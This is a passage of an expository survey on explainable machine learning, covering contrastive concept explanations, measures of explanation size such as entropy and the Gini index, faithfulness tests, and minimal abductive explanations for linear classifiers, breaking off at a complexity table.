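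Even with the formula corrected, the subtraction doesn't account for how common a concept is in each class. Suppose nine in ten of the chosen survivors had no positive nodes, compared with three in ten of the other patients. If the search returned "no positive axillary node" for both groups, the subtraction would still remove it from the survivors' side. Lipton's difference condition works well for two individuals, since a cause is either present in both histories or it isn't, but two groups can share a property and still differ greatly in how often they have it. Here the subtraction discards the number of cancerous nodes, which doctors use to judge how far a cancer has spread, and keeps the patient's generation.

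### Assigning ranks

The method ranks the predicted class's remaining concepts by importance, with tied concepts sharing a rank. It then ranks the contrast concepts. A contrast concept that took part in the subtraction gets the rank held by most of the concepts that resulted from it. A contrast concept that took no part gets the rank of the most similar remaining concept, if any is similar enough. Otherwise, it goes one place below the lowest rank. All concepts with the same rank form one explanation, and the user chooses a rank.

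For the 30-year-old patient, the final table is:

| Rank | Why survival | The contrast class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent Generation | G.I. Generation |
| 2 | (none) | Operation in the 1960s; operation in the 1950s; no positive axillary node |

A user who chooses rank 1 learns that the patient belongs to the Silent Generation, while most of the selected patients in the other class belong to the older G.I. Generation. This explanation is short and contrastive, and both parts are about the patients' generation.

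Rank 2 gives no reason for predicting survival. It lists only concepts from patients in the other class, and these are confusing. This patient also had an operation in the 1960s, so that concept doesn't distinguish the case from the contrast class. Someone who sees "no positive axillary node" listed under patients who died might conclude that having no cancerous nodes is a bad sign. The user is left with only one usable explanation.

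The table contains five concepts, though the patient's record has only three features. Even rank 1 has two concepts, so it is only one item shorter than the full record. The reduction might be larger for a record with hundreds of features, but Lécué and Wu don't test the method on one.

The method also does not check that a concept is true of the patient, because all the concepts come from other patients. This patient had one positive node, yet "no positive axillary node" was among the reasons for survival until the subtraction removed it. If the contrast class had lacked that concept, the explanation could have included this false statement. A simple check against the patient's record would prevent this.

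### Relevance without influence

A concept's weight depends on how close the chosen training cases are to the patient and how many of them share the concept. The method uses the classifier's predictions and decision boundary. It never changes a feature to see whether the prediction changes, so a top-ranked concept may have had no influence on the prediction.

Suppose a logistic regression has a weight of zero for the year of the operation, so the year can't affect its predictions. If most of the chosen survivors had their operations in the 1960s and most of the others had theirs in the 1950s, "operation in the 1960s" could still rank first. The explanation would then misdescribe the model, even though it is correct about the patients.

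The problem is less serious for nearest neighbours, where similar training cases determine the prediction by voting. If the method uses the same neighbours that voted, its local evidence comes from cases that affected the result. However, the patients on the hull may be too far away to vote, and the method mixes their concepts with the rest. It would be safer to score each feature by its effect on the prediction first, then translate the highest-scoring features into concepts.

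Lécué and Wu claim that their explanations improve human understanding, but their only evidence is one worked example. They report no user study, don't compare the method with any other, and don't test how often its concepts match what the model relied on. Only the choice of rank depends on the individual user, and they suggest that user profiles could replace that choice.

### Lécué's later work

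Two later projects that Lécué co-authored deal with parts of this problem, but neither revises the score, the importance formula or the ranking rule. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) ties the explanation directly to the model's output. In its example, the bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $35,000 instead of $30,000 and her balance $400 instead of $200.

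To find such an answer, a program searches for a changed application that gets the desired result from the model and differs as little as possible from the original. It measures the difference by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. Because the program runs the model on the changed application, it can confirm that the changes would alter the decision, which the 2018 concept method has no equivalent way to check.

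Mc Grath and colleagues measure size by counting the features that change. To reduce it, they add weights meant to steer the search towards features that separate accepted from refused applications well. They tested this on 5,000 applications from a set of home-equity loan records with 22 features:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average features changed, unweighted | Average features changed, weighted |
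|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 4.86 | 3.95 |
| Neural network | 0.71 | 8.88 | 8.34 |
| Gradient boosting (a combination of many small decision trees) | 0.74 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.01 |

The weights made explanations 11.2% smaller on average, but the choice of classifier made a much bigger difference. Gradient boosting produced explanations about a sixth the size of the neural network's and was slightly more accurate. A lender who wants short explanations may therefore gain more by changing the model than by improving the explanation tool.

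To make explanations more relevant to the user, another set of weights favors changes in the features where the refused applicant differs from similar applicants who got the loan. The aim is to give more realistic advice, since applicants can't change some features, such as past missed payments. These weights reduced explanation size less. Mc Grath and colleagues assume that smaller explanations are easier to understand, but don't test this with applicants. Their explanations also use raw feature names such as "NetFractionRevolvingBurden", the kind of wording that semantic uplift was meant to replace.

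The other project asked people which explanations they found intuitive. In *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue studied programs that predict missing facts about family relationships, using data on French royalty. One fact often has several valid explanations. In their data, a "brother" link has seven possible explanations and a "parent" link has nine. They had 42 people of 11 nationalities score the possible explanations, then used the average scores to grade two explanation tools.

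Halliwell (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, explains that if the grades left out these scores, a tool could get full marks for a valid explanation that people find unintuitive. Both tools did poorly, with overall scores of 0.18 and 0.11, and neither consistently gave the explanations that people had rated highest. Unlike the weights in the 2018 method, these ratings come from people. Because they are averages, though, they can identify an explanation that most people find natural but not the one that matters most to a particular person.

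## How the size of an explanation is measured

Lécué and Wu measured an explanation by counting its concepts, while Mc Grath and colleagues counted the features an applicant would have to change. These counts are easy to understand, but a concept that decided the prediction adds as much to them as one that barely affected it. They also depend on which concepts the designer put in the vocabulary.

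*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations without human participants, and sorts the proposals into 41 groups. (VXAI is the paper's abbreviation for the evaluation of explainable AI.) The group for size draws on 51 publications, more than all but two of the other groups. Few of the measures in the review come with a threshold for what counts as good, so a size score is mostly useful for comparing explanations with each other.

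### Explanations that score each concept

Many tools give each feature or concept a score for its relevance to the model. A positive score usually means that the concept counted towards the prediction, and a negative score that it counted against it. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, convert the scores s₁ to sₙ into shares of the total:

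pᵢ = |sᵢ| / (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)

The bars remove the sign, so evidence against "teapot" adds as much to the size as evidence for it. Here are the shares in two invented explanations of why a model labeled a photograph "teapot":

| Concept | Uneven explanation | Even explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spout | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Lid | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Handle | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Glaze | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Saucer | 0.05 | 0.05 |

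The simplest measure counts the concepts whose share is at least some threshold τ. With τ = 0.1, both explanations have a size of 3. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses the same threshold on the scores of words and word pieces, but divides the count by the total number of pieces. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object to counting every nonzero score because this treats a tiny score like a large one, which makes the count meaningless when the scores contain noise. A threshold fixes this, but the count then depends heavily on the value the designer chooses.

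A size curve shows the number of concepts at many thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, the uneven explanation has two concepts and the even one has three. At 0.4, the uneven explanation has one and the even one has none. The curves cross, so neither explanation is smaller at every threshold.

The curve is more useful than the area under it. For shares, the area is the sum of the shares, so it always equals 1. Dividing every share by the largest one first gives areas of 2.0 and 3.3, but these are just 1 divided by the largest share, so they don't depend on how the rest of the relevance is distributed.

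Another option is to choose what share of the relevance to cover, then add concepts from the most relevant down until they reach that share. Covering 70% takes two concepts in the uneven explanation and three in the even one.

Bhatt and colleagues use entropy, which measures how widely the relevance is spread:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one concept has all the relevance and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n concepts have equal shares. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The uneven explanation has an entropy of 1.84 bits and the even one 2.00 bits. Raising 2 to these powers gives 3.6 and 4.0, the numbers of equally relevant concepts that would have the same entropies.

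Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, which would give 1.28 and 1.38 for the same two results. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for programs that read documents, divides entropy by its maximum to get a value from 0 to 1. The two results would then be 0.79 and 0.86. Readers therefore need to check the formula before comparing entropies from different papers.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, can measure inequality of relevance too. With the shares sorted from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍ₙ₎, it is:

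G = 1 − 2 × the sum over k of p₍ₖ₎ × (n − k + ½)/n

The index is 0 when all shares are equal and rises as fewer concepts dominate. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) used it to test whether adversarial training makes a network's explanations more concise. *H-Sets* (2026) gives the index's maximum as 1, but the formula gives 1 − 1/n for n shares. The difference is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels, but with five concepts the highest possible score is 0.8.

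These measures answer different questions about the two teapot explanations:

| Measure | Uneven | Even | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a share of at least 0.1 | 3 | 3 | How many concepts pass a fixed bar? |
| Concepts needed for 70% of relevance | 2 | 3 | How many must someone read to get most of the relevance? |
| Entropy | 1.84 bits | 2.00 bits | Over how many concepts is the relevance spread? |
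| Gini index | 0.44 | 0.30 | How unequal are the shares? |

The second row is probably the most helpful for deciding how many concepts to put on a screen. It also shows how much the reader will miss, since the concepts left out account for up to 30% of the relevance.

The names and directions of these measures cause confusion. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, points out that a simple explanation has low entropy but a high Gini index. *Gender Bias in Explainability* calls the fraction of scores above its threshold "sparsity", although a lower fraction means a sparser explanation.

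### Improving the score without improving the explanation

Hurley and Rickard compared 15 measures of sparsity against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Two of the criteria are awkward for explanations, because designers often want to measure an explanation's length. "Babies" requires the sparsity score to rise when someone adds items with a value of zero, as inequality rises when people without wealth join a population. "Cloning" requires the score to stay the same when someone duplicates every item. Hurley and Rickard wanted to compare sets of different lengths without the length affecting the result.

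The table below shows how three changes affect the uneven teapot explanation. None of the changes alters the model or makes the explanation easier to read.

| Change | Concepts with a share of at least 0.1 | Entropy (bits) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.84 | 0.44 |
| Add five concepts with zero relevance | 3 | 1.84 | 0.72 |
| Split every concept into two equal halves | 4 | 2.84 | 0.44 |
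| Square the scores and recalculate the shares | 2 | 1.14 | 0.65 |

Adding irrelevant concepts greatly improves the Gini index, so a photograph with a large blank background can get a better score than a close-up of the same teapot. Splitting each concept in two doubles the length of the list but doesn't change the Gini index. Squaring improves all three scores by exaggerating the differences between concepts without changing their order.

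Measuring size by counting the concepts that reach a threshold can fail when relevance is spread thinly. If twenty concepts each have a share of 0.05, none reaches the threshold of 0.1, so the explanation has a size of zero, while the much simpler teapot explanations have a size of three. *Gender Bias in Explainability* therefore treats lower sizes as better, except for zero.

### Rules, graphs, changes and text

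An explanation may be a set of rules, such as "if the applicant missed two payments and has no savings, refuse". Each condition in a rule is called a literal, and researchers measure the explanation's size by counting the rules, the literals per rule, or the total number of literals. Three rules with two literals each have the same total as one rule with six, but an applicant covered by only one of the three short rules has to read two conditions instead of six. If several rules cover her, she may have to read them all, so Dembinsky and colleagues list overlap between rules as a separate measure.

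Decision trees have a similar problem. A tree in which every applicant answers four yes-or-no questions can have 15 different questions and 16 endings. Counting all of these gives a size of 31, but a single applicant's path has only four questions. The larger number suits an auditor who needs to understand the whole tree.

When an explanation is a graph, researchers measure its size by counting nodes (the items) and edges (the links between them). Ten nodes in a chain have nine edges, while ten nodes that all connect to each other have 45. Counting only nodes would give both graphs the same size, though the second is much harder to follow.

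Researchers usually measure explanations that describe what would change a decision by their sparsity, which is the number of features changed, and their proximity, which is how far the changed case is from the original. Suppose a bank would approve a loan if the applicant earned $5,000 more and had $200 more in her account, or if she doubled her income. The second explanation changes only one feature, but she would probably find the first more useful because doubling her income would be much harder.

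For written explanations, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest counting words or sentences. This favors jargon. For example, the feature name "NetFractionRevolvingBurden" from the home-equity loan records counts as one word, while a phrase that an applicant could understand would need several.

Compressed file size can be used to measure any type of explanation, on the assumption that simpler ones compress better. But compression reduces repetition, which isn't the same as making something simple for a reader. A picture that marks every pixel as equally important compresses to almost nothing but doesn't show the reader where to look. File size also depends on the format, so comparisons are only fair between explanations in the same format.

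### Why the vocabulary matters

A count depends on what the designer treats as one concept. Suppose someone replaces "spout", "lid" and "handle" with "teapot parts" in the even teapot explanation. The new concept has a share of 0.90, so the count above the threshold falls from 3 to 1 and the entropy falls from 2.00 to 0.57 bits. The model hasn't changed, and the reader now knows less about it. *DocXEval* calculates its size scores over groups of features, so its results also depend on the grouping.

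Broad concepts can also be useful. Suppose a hospital's explanation tool often cites the same five reasons for predicting survival: the patient is under 40, has no positive nodes, has a small tumor, has had no earlier cancer and had the operation promptly. The designer could call this combination a "favorable profile", which would reduce the count from five to one. A doctor who already uses the term would save time, but anyone else would need a definition that lists the same five concepts.

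Description length accounts for this by adding the cost of the dictionary to the cost of the message. Suppose the reader knows 31 concepts and the tool has a code with room for 32. Naming any concept takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so naming the five narrow concepts takes 25 bits. The new term takes 5 bits each time the tool uses it, plus 25 bits to define it once. (This leaves out small costs, such as marking where each explanation ends.)

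| Patients explained to the same reader | Narrow concepts only | New term and its definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 bits | 30 bits |
| 2 | 50 bits | 35 bits |
| 10 | 250 bits | 75 bits |

The new term makes the total longer for a patient who reads one explanation, but much shorter for a doctor who reads ten.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe the internal activity of another network by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Designers usually try to keep the number of active features low. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead estimate the length of the message, for which they give an upper limit:

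k × (B + log₂ D)

Here k is the number of active features, B is the number of bits needed to state how strongly each one is active, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. A larger dictionary makes each feature more expensive to name. They compare three ways to describe the activity of GPT-2, an early language model, for each token (a word or part of a word):

| Description | Active items | Message length by the formula |
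|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 bits |
| The network's own 768 numbers | 768 | 5,376 bits |
| A dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | About 2,006 bits |

The 768 numbers have a fixed order, so the message doesn't need labels for them. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which comes from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The correct figure still supports the argument, because the description with one item is longer than the one with 65. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because only the autoencoder loses information.

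The formula covers only the message. Their full definition also includes the dictionary, but they expect its size to matter little once it has been used for many messages. This is reasonable for researchers who study one network at length, but less so for Jane, who receives one letter from her bank and has to learn any new term to read it.

Counting active concepts can also encourage a designer to create unnecessary ones. Suppose spouts and handles each appear in half of all photographs, independently of each other. With one concept for each, a photograph has one active concept on average, and it takes 2 bits to state which are present. If a designer replaces them with "spout and handle", "spout only" and "handle only", the average count falls to 0.75, but the description length rises to 2.43 bits by Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula. If spouts and handles always appeared together, a single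 combined concept would be better because it would take 1 bit instead of 2.

Description length also favors ontologies, where one concept is a kind of another. Suppose half of all photographs show an animal and half of those animals are birds. A vocabulary with "bird" and "other animal" needs only one concept per animal and takes 1.62 bits per photograph on average. Stating whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird takes only 1.50 bits, even though it uses two concepts for every bird. Minimizing the number of concepts would never lead to this arrangement, though it matches how people organize such concepts.

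Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that reproduced the images equally well. Those with the fewest active features had mostly memorized whole digits, and those with the most had learned small fragments. The one with the shortest description had learned pen strokes that occur in several digits. The strokes look like the most sensible parts, but this is the researchers' own judgment, and they didn't ask other people to rate the pictures.

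### Cognitive chunks

A cognitive chunk is a unit that a reader handles as one item. The idea goes back to the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that short-term memory can hold only a limited number of chunks, however much information each contains. If he was right, description length measures the wrong thing for a human reader, because two explanations with the same number of bits can place very different demands on memory.

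The number of chunks in an explanation depends on the reader. A demographer may handle "Silent Generation" as one chunk, while someone who doesn't know the term has to keep in mind the name, the range of birth years and the connection between them. The count can also fall with practice. After explaining "favorable profile" to the same doctor several times, a tool might reasonably count it as one chunk.

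A program can count the concepts in an explanation without information about the reader, but counting chunks requires a record or estimate of what the reader knows. Designers therefore tend to count concepts and assume that each is one chunk. This assumption is safest when the vocabulary comes from the people who will read the explanations.

### The size of one explanation and the number of explanations

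When a tool shows several explanations for one prediction, its designer has to report the number of explanations separately from their size. A reader usually needs every concept in an explanation, but one explanation may be sufficient without the others. A screen with six concepts could therefore show one explanation with six concepts or six explanations with one concept each. The six separate explanations are much easier to use because the reader can stop after the first.

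For explanations by example, Dembinsky and colleagues measure size by the number of examples. This can obscure how much each example contains. An explanation that shows three similar patients has a size of three whether it gives three facts about each patient or thirty.

Showing more alternatives gives users more choice but also more to read. Suppose a bank offers a refused applicant three alternatives, each changing two features. Together, the alternatives might involve only three features if they overlap, or six if they don't. Dembinsky and colleagues use a separate group of measures for diversity, which give higher scores to alternatives that differ more from each other. A tool that scores well on diversity will often put more on the screen, even though no single explanation is longer.

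The average size over many predictions can hide a very large explanation. If 99 explanations have one concept each and one has 101, the average is two. Reporting the largest size as well would reveal the unreadable explanation.

### Why size needs a measure of faithfulness

An empty explanation gets a perfect score on any measure that counts concepts, words or rules, because it contains none. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a tool that returns the same concept for every input. Its explanations are always short, but they are unlikely to be correct.

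To detect such cases, a designer can test whether the concepts in an explanation are enough to reproduce the model's output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) collects several tests of this kind. One keeps the concepts that the explanation marks as important, replaces everything else with a neutral baseline value, and measures how far the output moves from the original. A small change means that the explanation left out little of importance. In this invented example, the model gives the original photograph a score of 0.90 for "teapot":

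| Concepts kept | Size | Score for "teapot" | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Saucer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Spout | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Spout and lid | 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| All five | 5 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The explanations "saucer" and "spout" are the same size, but only "spout" explains much of the score. If the designer accepts a change of up to 0.10, "spout and lid" is the smallest adequate explanation in the table. Listing all five concepts is slightly more faithful, but makes the explanation more than twice as large.

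This test can't detect padding, because adding an irrelevant concept doesn't worsen the result. A complementary test removes the important concepts and checks that the output changes a lot. The results of both tests depend on the baseline. For example, painting over the spout in gray may leave a spout-shaped patch that the model still recognizes, while blurring the whole area may also remove the handle.

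Size and faithfulness can conflict. If a model relies equally on twenty features, an accurate explanation has to be long, and a tool that reports only three omits the other seventeen. Comparisons between tools should therefore use the same model and the same predictions. Otherwise, a tool may appear concise only because its test model was simpler.

The conflict also arises when researchers combine explanations. Bhatt and colleagues give an example where one tool assigns scores of −1 and 0 to two features, and another assigns 0 and 1. Each explanation has an entropy of zero, but their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has the highest entropy possible for two features. They therefore designed procedures that look for a combination with low entropy. These procedures compare only entropies and don't rerun the model, so a designer has to check separately whether the simpler result is still faithful.

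Dembinsky and colleagues warn about using one measure both to produce explanations and to judge them. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If a tool searches for the explanation with the fewest concepts, a low count shows that the search worked, but not that people will find the explanation easier to understand or that the model used the concepts the tool kept.

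## Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction

Replacing the omitted concepts with a baseline tests an explanation against only one alternative. For example, the spout and lid may be enough to keep the label "teapot" when the rest of the photograph is gray, but not when the rest shows a watering can. A stricter test requires the prediction to stay the same whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a set of features that passes this test but would fail if any feature were removed from the set. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that it is also called a "sufficient reason" or "prime implicant explanation".

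### Sets that guarantee and sets that change

Suppose a bank scores loan applications on four features: payment history (x₁), income (x₂), savings (x₃) and years at the current address (x₄). Each feature runs from 0 to 1. The score is:

4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 6

The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 0. An applicant with the highest value on every feature, (1, 1, 1, 1), scores 4 and gets the loan.

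Payment history and income guarantee the approval if the bank still approves when x₁ and x₂ stay at 1 and the other two features take their worst value, 0. The score is then 4 + 3 − 6 = 1, so the bank does approve. Payment history and savings give 0, which is just enough for approval, but payment history and address give −1, which is too low. Testing every set this way leaves three abductive explanations: {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

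The set {x₂, x₃, x₄} is subset-minimal, because dropping any of its features breaks the guarantee. It isn't minimum-size, because {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} also guarantee approval with only two features. A program can easily return the larger set. One common procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping any feature whose removal would break the guarantee. If it tries x₁ first, the other three still guarantee approval, so it drops x₁, the feature with the largest weight, and has to keep the rest. If it starts with x₄ and works backwards, it ends with {x₁, x₂}.

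A minimal change set answers the opposite question, which is what would have to change for the bank to refuse. Lowering x₁ to 0 brings the score down to 0, so the bank still approves. Lowering x₁ and x₄ brings it to −1, and the bank refuses. The minimal change sets are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃}. Two of these are also abductive explanations, which is a coincidence of the numbers. (Formal papers call minimal change sets "contrastive explanations", although they don't compare the applicant with anyone.)

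### How each kind of set determines the other

One set hits another if they have at least one member in common. In the loan example, every abductive explanation hits every minimal change set. The table shows which features they share:

| Abductive explanation | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁, x₃} | {x₁, x₄} | {x₂, x₃} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁, x₂} | x₁, x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₂ |
| {x₁, x₃} | x₁ | x₁, x₃ | x₁ | x₃ |
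| {x₂, x₃, x₄} | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₂, x₃ |

For any classifier, an abductive explanation and a change set must share at least one feature. If they shared none, someone could change the features in the change set while holding those in the explanation fixed. The prediction would then have to stay the same and also be able to change, which is impossible.

Conversely, any set of features that hits every minimal change set guarantees the prediction. If it didn't, changing some of the remaining features could alter the prediction, so those features would contain a minimal change set that the original set doesn't hit. The abductive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal change set and, by the same reasoning, the minimal change sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every abductive explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived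 this duality from older results about contradictory logical formulas.

Once a program has found all the minimal change sets, it can use the duality to find a minimum-size abductive explanation, which is the smallest set that hits them all. In the loan example, no single feature hits every change set. Payment history comes closest but is not in {x₂, x₃}, so the smallest explanation has two features. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always finishes in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and most researchers believe none exists. Even so, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can find one in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching for the explanation directly.

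The duality also identifies features that play no part in a prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set. Suppose the bank adds a fifth feature with a weight of 0.5, and the applicant also has a 1 on it. The feature raises her score but leaves both lists of sets unchanged, so it belongs to no abductive explanation and no minimal change set.

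### The greedy method for linear models

For a linear model such as the bank's, a program can find a minimum-size explanation without listing any change sets. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, gave a method that relies on how much each feature adds to the worst possible score. With nothing fixed, the applicant's worst possible score is −6. Fixing a feature at its actual value raises this by the feature's guaranteed gain, which is its actual contribution minus its lowest possible contribution. The gains here are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The method has three steps:

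1. Compute the guaranteed gain of each feature.
2. Sort the features from the largest gain to the smallest.
3. Add features in that order until the worst possible score is high enough to keep the prediction.

Payment history raises the worst score from −6 to −2, and income raises it to 1. The program stops there and returns {x₁, x₂}.

No explanation can be shorter than the one the program finds. Suppose the program stops after k features. The first k − 1 features on the sorted list weren't enough, and they have the largest gains, so no set of k − 1 or fewer features is enough. Computing the gains and going down the list take time proportional to the number of features, n. Sorting takes longer, so the total time grows in proportion to n log n.

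In this case, ranking the features and minimizing their number are the same task. A designer can sort once, cut the list where the guarantee begins, and show the result in order. This works because every feature costs the same to include. If the designer gave features different costs, for example because "payment history" is easier to read than a technical ratio, the task would become a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. (A knapsack problem asks for the best selection of items when each has its own cost and value.)

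The gains depend on the applicant as well as the model. If her payment history were 0.25 instead of 1, its gain would be 1, the same as her address's. She would still get the loan, but the smallest explanation would need income, savings and either payment history or address. Payment history would tie for last in the ranking despite having the largest weight. Other scoring rules can rank the same four features differently.

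The method also covers naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply the probabilities of each feature value in a class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model becomes linear. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example that guesses a person's age group from which of four radio stations they like. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, the gains for stations 1 to 4 are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, and the prediction "young" requires a total above 12.26. Liking station 1 and disliking station 2 are enough to guarantee the prediction, because their gains add up to 12.33. Liking station 3 has no gain because it is evidence that the listener is older.

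With a small change, the method lists every abductive explanation. The program goes through the sorted features, tries including and then excluding each one, and abandons a branch when the remaining gains can't reach the target. For the loan, it finds {x₁, x₂}, then {x₁, x₃}. It abandons the branch with only x₁ and x₄, then finds {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

Marques-Silva and colleagues used this method to list abductive explanations for 94,174 predictions by naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets, stopping at a million explanations per prediction. They found an average of about 29,000 per prediction, and listing them never took more than 12 seconds for one prediction. Minimizing size narrows the choice but may still leave ties. For the loan, the greedy method returns {x₁, x₂}, although {x₁, x₃} is just as short.

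### When the model may abstain

Some classifiers decline to predict when the evidence is weak, so that a person can decide instead. A linear model can do this by abstaining whenever its score lies between two thresholds. When the model predicts, the greedy method still works, with the relevant threshold in place of 0. Explaining an abstention is harder because the explanation must keep the score above the lower threshold and below the upper one.

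Suppose the bank abstains when the score is from −2 to 2, and an applicant has the values (1, 1, 0, 0). Her score is 1, so the bank passes her application to a loan officer. With nothing fixed, the score could be anywhere from −6 to 4. An explanation has to raise the lowest possible score by at least 4 and reduce the highest possible score by at least 2. Each feature helps with only one of these:

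| Feature fixed | Increase in the lowest score | Reduction in the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history (x₁ = 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Income (x₂ = 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Savings (x₃ = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Address (x₄ = 0) | 0 | 1 |

The smallest explanation is payment history and savings. A program that sorted the features by effect size would add payment history, then income, then savings, and return one feature too many. Ranking doesn't produce the smallest set here because income adds nothing once payment history satisfies the lower limit.

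Here a program could keep two rankings, one for each limit, because every value is at one end of its range. A value in the middle helps with both limits, so the program has to weigh a feature that helps a little on both sides against features that help a lot on one. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, solve this with an integer program, which is an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each feature has a variable z that is 1 if the explanation includes the feature and 0 if it doesn't. For this applicant, the program minimizes z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ subject to two constraints:

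- −6 + 4z₁ + 3z₂ ≥ −2
- 4 − 2z₃ − z₄ ≤ 2

Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but this kind has only two constraints however many features there are.

### How short the guaranteed explanations are

Fernandes and Rocha's method, MINABRO, uses the greedy algorithm for predictions and the integer program for abstentions. They compared it with two other methods, AbLinRO and Anchors, on logistic regression models for ten public datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. AbLinRO drops features one at a time, so its explanations are subset-minimal but not always minimum-size. Anchors, a widely used tool, searches for a short if-then rule. It tests each rule on random variations of the case and accepts one that seems to hold at least 95% of the time.

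The table gives the average number of features per explanation, first for predictions and then for abstentions:

| Dataset | Features available | MINABRO | AbLinRO | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.4 / 1.0 |
| Vertebral Column | 6 | 4.3 / 5.1 | 4.4 / 5.1 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Pima Indians | 8 | 4.2 / 8.0 | 4.6 / 8.0 | 2.5 / 5.3 |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 7.2 / 6.8 | 7.4 / 6.6 | 2.6 / 2.8 |
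| Credit Card | 29 | 15.8 / 17.3 | 20.3 / 20.4 | 0.2 / 7.6 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Covertype | 54 | 20.1 / 43.6 | 22.6 / 44.5 | 4.5 / 5.4 |
| Spambase | 57 | 28.2 / 44.0 | 30.2 / 48.9 | 1.2 / 2.2 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.3 / 39.3 | 52.4 / 48.8 | 2.7 / 2.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten 3s and 8s) | 784 | 253.2 / 533.0 | 361.3 / 573.3 | 0.2 / 0.0 |

Minimizing size shortened explanations considerably on some datasets. On MNIST, MINABRO's explanations were 30% shorter than AbLinRO's, but they still had about 253 pixels, too many to use as a list of reasons. Only the Breast Cancer explanations were short compared with the number of features available, which requires one or two features to outweigh all the others combined.

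Anchors usually gave much shorter explanations, though not on Breast Cancer. Its rules aren't guaranteed to hold, because a rule that holds in a random sample can fail outside it. On Credit Card and MNIST, it often returned an empty rule, meaning one with no conditions. Fernandes and Rocha point out that such a rule already holds 95% of the time if nearly all cases belong to one class. They didn't measure how often the Anchors rules were wrong, so the experiment shows how much length the guarantee adds but not how many errors it prevents.

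For abstentions on Heart Disease, MINABRO's explanations were slightly longer than AbLinRO's (6.84 features against 6.61), even though MINABRO is meant to find explanations of minimum size. This could not happen if both methods explained the same cases correctly. Fernandes and Rocha don't comment on the discrepancy.

MINABRO was also much faster. On the nine smaller datasets, its average time per explanation was between 1.4 and 5.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.17 to 4.6 seconds for AbLinRO and 0.06 to 67 seconds for Anchors. On MNIST, MINABRO took 0.02 seconds to explain a prediction and 0.17 seconds to explain an abstention, while AbLinRO took over a minute and Anchors took four to five minutes.

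AbLinRO is slow more because of its implementation than because the task is difficult. It calls a general-purpose solver once for each feature, although for a linear model a few additions give the highest and lowest possible scores. A version that used this shortcut would probably be fast too.

### Trees and neural networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to explain three kinds of model whose features are all yes-or-no:

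| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
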